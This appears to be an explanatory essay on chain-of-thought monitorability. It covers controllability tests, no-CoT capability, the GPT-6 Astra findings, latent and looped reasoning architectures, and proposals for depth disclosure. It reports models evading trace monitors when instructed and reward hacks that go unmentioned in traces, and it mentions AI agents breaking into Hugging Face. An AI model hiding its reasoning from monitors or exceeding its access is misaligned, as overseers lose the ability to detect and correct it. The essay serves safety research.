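| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column shows the best result from the first 300 steps, which is partly luck and makes later gains look smaller. Even so, the ranking suggests that monitorability depends on the tasks a model is trained on. Training on science made Qwen3-4B less monitorable on programming and on tests of deliberate underperformance. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following tasks after general training brought its best score to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for general training alone.

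A developer can't assume that a model that has become better at a task has also become easier to monitor on it. In the distilled model, scores and monitorability rose together in mathematics, but the correlation between them was often negative in other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in programming.

It is also doubtful that the early gains mean the models relied more on their traces. The more monitorable versions gave less varied responses and attended more to the prompt, but they often attended less to the trace when answering. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention them more often. Training with room for longer traces also tended to limit the gains, which seems to contradict Guan and colleagues. But they compared one model at different effort settings, whereas *Monitorability as a Free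 Gift* compared models trained under different length limits.

Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for more concern about training at the frontier. It proves that RLVR permits unlimited drift away from ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, drift arose when models learned reasoning tasks that the base model could not already do. Koller also proves that a developer can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, and concludes that better monitorability at the frontier will mean lower performance. The size of that loss is uncertain. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language limited one kind of drift and reduced accuracy slightly at most. Drift also reduces monitorability only if it hides what the monitor is looking for, which tests like Guan and colleagues' should detect.

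### Two indirect measures

Direct tests need examples of the behaviour, and well-behaved models produce few. Researchers therefore also use two indirect measures, which correspond roughly to the position paper's two reasons. No-CoT capability is a model's ability to solve tasks without writing a trace. The higher it is, the fewer tasks require a trace. Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the content or form of its trace. A model with high controllability could more easily override its propensity to think out loud.

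In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability called CoT-Control. It pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions that apply only to the trace, such as writing in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the trace. The score is the share of traces that comply.

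Controllability scores for current frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning lowered scores. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on mathematics, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but acknowledged that it did not understand why scores were low or whether they would stay low.

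Evaluators usually express no-CoT capability in human working time. They give the model mathematics problems, make it answer immediately, and estimate how long a strong contest student would need for the hardest problems it can solve. This estimate is the model's "time horizon". The student may spend most of that time on something a network recalls or computes in parallel, so a horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that the model can silently plan a deception that would take a person 30 minutes.

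This capability seems to grow with ordinary progress in pretraining. Developers track that progress with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The expression in brackets is the imitation loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and asked all frontier companies to publish the relationship for their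 own models.

One plausible reason is that people often write a result without showing the working. To predict the token after "the product of 17 and 23 is", a model has to do the multiplication within a forward pass, and pretraining strengthens any computation that helps. Larger networks tend to have lower perplexity and more layers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction is the cause.

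### Why the findings on reinforcement learning differ

The November study also found that reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase controllability, whereas OpenAI had reported eight months earlier that reinforcement learning reduced it.

Longer traces may explain part of the earlier decline. If a model follows an instruction in each sentence with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it will follow the instruction throughout a 20-sentence trace 82% of the time, but throughout a 200-sentence trace only 13% of the time. If the OLMo model's traces grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, its score would have dropped even if its per-sentence rate had stayed the same.

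The tasks were probably different too. The OLMo model earned rewards for mathematics, which gave it little incentive to practise following instructions. Frontier models now train in environments where, according to Pachocki, reasoning is "increasingly blended" with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and a model that learns to control one kind of text may carry the skill over to another. Model-written data could add to this by giving the base model examples of how reasoning models write, before reinforcement learning begins.

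The difference between a small academic model and a large commercial one cannot be the whole explanation. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies at OpenAI, said after Astra's release that controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with the company's previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 essay that quotes him, treats the reversal as a sign that something else in OpenAI's training had changed. An experiment that varied the training tasks and compared traces of equal length would help separate these possibilities.

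In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, instruction-following tasks produced some of the largest gains in monitorability, even though such tasks could plausibly raise controllability too. A model may be able to control its trace without using that ability to leave things out. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as scaling continues.

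### GPT-6 Astra and the trend

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives figures behind the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces were much more controllable. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Because the comparison holds length roughly constant, Astra's tendency to write shorter traces doesn't explain the gap, but it widens the gap in practice because short traces are easier to control.

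Before release, AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes, roughly ten times that of earlier OpenAI models. AISI had limited time for testing, and it warned that the figure might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

On OpenAI's standard tests, which don't instruct the model to evade a monitor, Astra revealed less, mainly because it wrote less. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitorability stayed close to perfect on some tests and fell mostly in areas such as destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where someone might judge the model badly for its reasoning. Those tasks may also be the ones that need a trace least, so the pattern does not by itself show that Astra withholds anything. Asking Astra to be more monitorable did not help, which is odd because it follows other instructions about its trace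 well. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra and other recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment. But a monitor that caught 90% of Sol's incidents and 45% of Astra's would also halve the flags with no change in behaviour. Detection probably fell by much less than that if the simulation used a monitor like OpenAI's production system, which also reads actions, because monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. At least part of the improvement is therefore likely to be real, but the flag count doesn't show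 how much.

In wider work published on 2 December 2026, AISI looked beyond Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in a report that May. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) bases this finding on AISI's own pre-release testing, so the evidence for the trend no longer comes only from OpenAI's measurements.

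According to an article on the findings by the Chinese news site ifeng, Astra's no-CoT horizon was about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had exceeded about 6 minutes. That is higher than the September estimate, but contamination remains a concern unless AISI used problems that Astra could not have seen. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, as expected, since a longer trace gives a model more chances to slip. AISI limits this finding to models given explicit instructions and has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

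### Whether capability explains the decline

Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the trace or changes in architecture. He said controllability correlates strongly with no-CoT capability across several generations of OpenAI's models. Pachocki also expects smarter models to need their traces less and to manipulate their own reasoning better, but his explanation includes how OpenAI trains and uses its models, which increasingly mixes reasoning with supervised communication.

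The main objection is that Astra departs too far from the earlier trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the no-CoT horizon expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes. The essay suggests several other likely causes, including a reported architecture change and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of companies reading traces.

Whether Astra looks like an outlier depends partly on whether it is included when fitting the trend line. OpenAI's line relating perplexity to no-CoT capability includes Astra, which pulls the line towards it. In a later post, draganover redrew the line without Astra. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, Astra then lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. If that figure is right, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but contamination still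 could, as could a change in architecture that raised no-CoT capability without a matching fall in perplexity.

Comparisons between companies fit poorly with the view that capability drives controllability. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, scores higher on CoT-Control than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models outscore OpenAI's. A reply there calls Gemini 3.1 Pro an outlier in other respects too. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is far more capable than many earlier models, scored only 0.2%.

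Training pressure on the trace is an obvious possible cause of such differences. Cheng quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run where rewards could depend on the trace. The share of reward hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. In a comparable run where rewards could not depend on the trace, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's models, some of which were accidentally trained with graded traces, also had more control than OpenAI's models before Astra. This evidence does not show that such pressure affected Astra, and OpenAI denies that it did, but it does show that a developer's methods can matter as much as a model's general ability.

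The two measures probably need separate explanations. The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability holds for many models and has a plausible mechanism, so better pretraining very likely accounts for part of Astra's longer horizon. Capability explains controllability much less well, because controllability varies between companies in ways that don't follow capability, and it changed direction during OpenAI's own reinforcement learning. OpenAI is best placed to test this, since it could retrain smaller versions of Astra with one change removed at a time.

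The cause of the decline determines what developers can do about it. If the decline comes from particular training choices, a company can reverse them, perhaps with some loss of performance. If it comes from capability itself, every company that builds a better base model will face it, and OpenAI would have to decide when to stop. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises to tolerate only a limited further loss of monitorability unless it finds other ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but it does not say what the limit is.

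## Reasoning outside text

Better pretraining lets a model do more without a written trace, even if its architecture stays the same. Developers can also change the architecture so that more of the reasoning happens in vectors. Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a model passes on as vectors of numbers instead of text. All language models do some of it, since each layer passes vectors to the next, but the term usually refers to designs that let a model compute for longer before it writes a token.

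Some designs for reasoning outside text feed a vector from the end of the network back to its start, where a token would normally go. Others run the same layers several times for each token. People often call both "neuralese", but the two designs differ greatly in how hard they are to train and how much reasoning they could hide.

### Vectors in place of tokens

Much of this work goes back to Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Between forward passes, an ordinary model turns its last layer's output into a token and the token back into a vector. Coconut skips both conversions during latent reasoning. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, a special token switches the model to latent reasoning, and the last layer's vector at each position then becomes the input at the next. After a fixed number of positions (six in their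 experiments), another special token switches the model back to writing text for its answer.

A vector can hold much more than a token, and the model doesn't have to settle on one word. If a problem has three routes to a solution, a written trace has to take them one at a time, but a vector could in principle hold all three with different degrees of confidence. Several theoretical papers argue that latent models can therefore search many routes in parallel. The method is also quick. On arithmetic word problems, a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps used 31 tokens on average, while Coconut used 9, counting its six vectors.

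The Full-bandwidth Transformer, published in August 2026, still writes tokens as usual. According to Raschka, a trained gate mixes each token's vector with the last layer's output from the previous step to form the next input. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter traces on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, with equal or better accuracy, but this reduction disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the traces as much.

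### The same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes each token through the same layers more than once before predicting the next token. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018.

Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. A token's vector passes through all 22 of the model's layers twice, making 44 layer applications, before the model chooses a token. The second pass uses the same weights as the first but produces a different result because the first pass has changed the vector. Everything the model writes, including any reasoning trace, is still ordinary text.

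Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs. Running 22 layers twice still takes about as much computation per token as running 44 separate layers, and the software still has to store as many vectors for earlier tokens. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the stored vectors between the two passes, which halved the storage but made the model worse. A third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

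Other models loop far more. A 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model from 2025 has two initial layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two final layers. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so users could choose the number later. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. This fits another 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how many facts a network of a given size could store.

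Comparing a looped network with a smaller one, or one that uses less compute, can easily exaggerate the gain from looping. *SMELT*, a paper from September 2026, tested a network that runs the middle half of its layers twice. To make the comparison fair, the researchers narrowed the network to offset the extra compute, then restored the total number of parameters by adding experts, parts of the network that process only some of the tokens. From curves fitted to models of up to 54 billion parameters, they estimate that a looped network needs 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same loss. On a $1 billion training run, this would save $68–180 million.

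Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports a much larger saving, 50–90% of computing power at equal performance. The article doesn't name the studies behind this figure, and *SMELT*'s matched comparison is better evidence. The saving is still large enough to interest any company that trains frontier models.

The designs differ most in how long a computation they allow between consecutive readable tokens. The table gives the number of dependent layer steps for a 22-layer network.

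| Design | Longest chain that does not pass through a written token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 22 |
| All layers run twice | 44 |
| Six vectors in place of tokens, as in Coconut | 154 |
| Vector feedback alongside a written trace of 1,000 tokens | 22,000 |

A model with vector feedback can write a thousand readable tokens while its vectors carry computation continuously from the first token to the last. The text would then no longer be the only way to sustain a long computation, which removes the main reason to expect that difficult reasoning must appear in it. Looping twice, by contrast, only doubles how much the model can compute before it has to write something down.

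### Training without words

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to intermediate steps that are vectors. If a developer samples 16 rollouts for one question from a Coconut model, the six vectors are identical in all 16, because the model does not sample anything until it starts to write its answer. GRPO can compare the answers, but it has no different lines of reasoning to compare, and the vectors have no probabilities for it to raise or lower. Developers could add random noise to the vectors or adjust them by backpropagation, but they would then lose the simple method that made reasoning models practical.

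Training also becomes slower. When each input depends on the last layer's output at the previous position, the network has to process the positions in order and can no longer learn from a whole example in a single pass. Six vectors slow training only slightly, but a thousand would require about a thousand successive passes for each example.

There is no dataset of good reasoning in vectors to train on, so Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps. Each stage of training replaces one more written step with a vector, until no written steps are left. CODI trains a model that reasons in writing alongside a latent model, which reasons in vectors, and pulls the latent model's internal vectors at a key token towards those of the writing model. Both methods therefore still need written traces for training.

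Looped transformers avoid all three problems. They learn from ordinary text, process all its positions in parallel, and produce tokens with probabilities that reinforcement learning can change. This is probably why researchers have scaled looping to larger models than pure vector feedback.

### Reading the vectors

If people could translate the vectors back into words, latent reasoning would threaten oversight much less. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used arithmetic problems and ProsQA, a logic test in which a model decides whether something belongs to a category by following statements of the form "every A is a B". They trained each method separately on each task.

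| Method | Arithmetic: GPT-2 | Arithmetic: Llama | ProsQA: GPT-2 | ProsQA: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

The ProsQA scores may be weaker evidence for parallel search than they appear. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early, the models almost always gave the same answers on ProsQA and on an easier logic test, even with no latent vectors at all. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47–98% of their steps before their answers settled.

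In a second experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic tests, latent reasoning then scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately, which means its earlier high scores had come from training on worked solutions rather than from the vectors.

On arithmetic, cutting the latent reasoning short did change the answers. But even there, the models with three modes scored at most 5.9 points higher with latent reasoning than with an immediate answer, and slightly lower in two of four cases. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four cases, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. These models were far from the rich private reasoning that the theory allows.

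The researchers read the vectors on arithmetic problems by applying the network's output layer to each vector and listing the ten most likely tokens. In one problem, a woman spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's vectors, 30 was the most likely token at an early position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end.

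A search program checked whether the lists contained a complete known solution, with each step's inputs appearing before its result. It found one in up to 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because the program had ten candidates at every position and a median of five accepted solutions per problem. To address this, a further test changed the prompt. If the woman solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, a vector that really holds the product should change from 30 to 40. Using this check, and without knowing the solution in advance, the researchers found a verified trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

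The results are encouraging for Coconut and CODI, but they are much weaker evidence about a frontier model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. Both models learned from written arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that their vectors resemble it. Longer training by reward could move the vectors away from written arithmetic, as it can move written reasoning away from ordinary language, and a plan is much harder to recognise than a list of numbers. The failures also tend to occur when a model goes wrong, which is when an overseer most needs an explanation.

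### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Most of this was a specialist subject until 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Hashim notes that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The source said the technique improved the model's performance but would make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Greenblatt was mainly worried about what would happen if OpenAI extended the technique until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts had a concern similar to Greenblatt's. They told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own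 traces than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend.

Pachocki replied on social media within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his statement. Kahn treats the looping as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it. Raschka considers it highly likely but unconfirmed, and points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description.

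Which of these is true matters little for oversight, because 44 separate layers and 22 layers run twice allow equally long hidden computations. Pachocki's figure is therefore more informative than a confirmation of looping would have been. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number), Astra would have at most 200 layer steps per token and would still have to write out intermediate steps for much longer computations. A model that passed vectors from token to token would not fit Pachocki's description, since its depth would grow with every token it wrote. Some critics accepted this, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true and welcomed the reply as a sign that the change was small.

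But depth measures only how many steps a model can take in sequence, not how much it achieves with them. Despite Astra's modest depth, its estimated no-CoT time horizon, which measures what it can do without writing, rose sharply. Outsiders also cannot check the factor of two, because OpenAI has not published the figures or the method behind it.

Raschka argues that looping does not necessarily hide a model's reasoning. A looped model can do more computation before each token, but it still writes a trace and reads it back. Kahn's article misleadingly describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer. If Astra writes less, that may simply be because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka compares two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but few people would call Sol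 much less interpretable for that reason. In Raschka's view, the only valid concern is that looped models might present fake traces more often, and there is no strong evidence that they do.

Raschka is right that nobody has shown that looping caused Astra's lower monitorability, but the second part of Raschka's argument is too narrow. A model that can settle a question before it writes anything may leave the deciding factor out of its trace, so a trace can fail an overseer without being fake. In November, OpenAI listed some architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a trace, and draganover suggests that looping can add to the effect of better pretraining. This is compatible with Pachocki's reply if the architecture played only a small part in Astra. OpenAI could test the architecture's effect by training two smaller models with the same compute and data, one looped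 and one not, and comparing what they leave out of their traces.

### Whether to promise readable reasoning

Three days after the release, Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind*, which explains why OpenAI relies on traces. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, so they need to observe it. If training rewards only the outcome of reasoning, it doesn't directly reward the model for reasoning in a way that conceals a bad aim.

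In the essay, Pachocki also concedes that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, and he does not promise to keep its models reasoning in text. He hopes to combine trace monitoring with monitors that read the network's internal activity, and expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. He wants binding safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist.

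Others at the company wanted a firmer position. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak had said that a move to architectures that reason in latent space was probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. After the news about Astra, while still at OpenAI, he said he would love frontier companies to jointly commit to never training unmonitorable latent-reasoning models.

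Companies would find such a commitment easier to keep if their rivals made it too. Each might prefer that all of them kept readable traces, yet fear losing customers to a rival that didn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made this point to Pachocki, warning that others might go further even if OpenAI stopped. Kahn mentions that unreadable reasoning also has a commercial advantage because competitors cannot easily train their own models on it.

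So far, however, the published gains give companies only a moderate reason to go further. *SMELT* found a useful saving from running some layers twice, and Nanbeige's developers did not think a third pass was worthwhile. Companies would therefore give up fairly little by committing to limits now. They would give up more after building their training methods, products and monitoring around a model that reasons in vectors, so there is a case for agreeing on limits early.

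Another argument for reasoning in text is that it helps people investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' traces was one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to reconstruct what had happened. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) discuss this and similar incidents in *Suspicious Minds*. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability for capability.

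Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued the opposite in September. He thinks readable traces were always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that a strategy built on them will eventually fail. He argued that coordinating the whole industry around them could distract it from better methods and make people too confident in the meantime. Overconfidence is a real danger, because a company could keep its promise to reason in text while its models' traces became steadily less informative. That danger is a reason to develop other methods as well, but it doesn't justify giving up traces before those methods work. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation made a similar reply.

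A commitment to reasoning in "text" is also hard to define. Every model computes in vectors between tokens, so a company could honestly say that its model reasons in text while making this hidden computation longer each year. A ban on loops would be arbitrary, since it would forbid running 22 layers twice but allow 44 separate layers. A limit on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations between readable points, would treat both designs alike and also cover feeding vectors back into the model.

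Disclosure could come before any limit. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies for three things:

- They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. The reports would cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
- They would share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts examine it and run their own tests. In some of these tests, the experts would train a model to carry out a forbidden side task without its trace giving it away.
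- They would publish a policy that names the architectures they consider risky, the evidence they would need before using one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The verification would not have to expose trade secrets. An outside evaluator could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements, and the company could state the depth as a multiple of an open model's. Pachocki's factor of two is a rough version of such a report, but it lacks the method and the verification.

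Measuring depth alone would have given little warning about Astra, whose ability to work without a trace grew much faster than its depth. Redwood suggests also comparing a new method's effect on capability without a trace to its effect on overall capability, which would catch this kind of change. The proposal also acknowledges that agents could exchange stored vectors while adding very little depth, and it would require companies to report such communication separately.

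The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote in 2025, had already recommended that developers measure monitorability and publish the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this recommendation into a duty to report monitorability to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The regulator could learn from these reports that a new architecture has made a model harder to monitor. But the duty does not require developers to preserve monitorability, and if the reports stay confidential, outside researchers will still depend on what companies choose to publish.

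Regulators who wanted to go further could set a ceiling on opaque depth and require a new monitorability review before a company exceeds it. This would slow a race towards reasoning in vectors without permanently fixing one architecture, and a company could earn an exception by showing that people can reliably read its model's vectors. Even with a ceiling, better pretraining could reduce a model's need for a trace, so the review would have to test what monitors actually catch, including in models below the ceiling.
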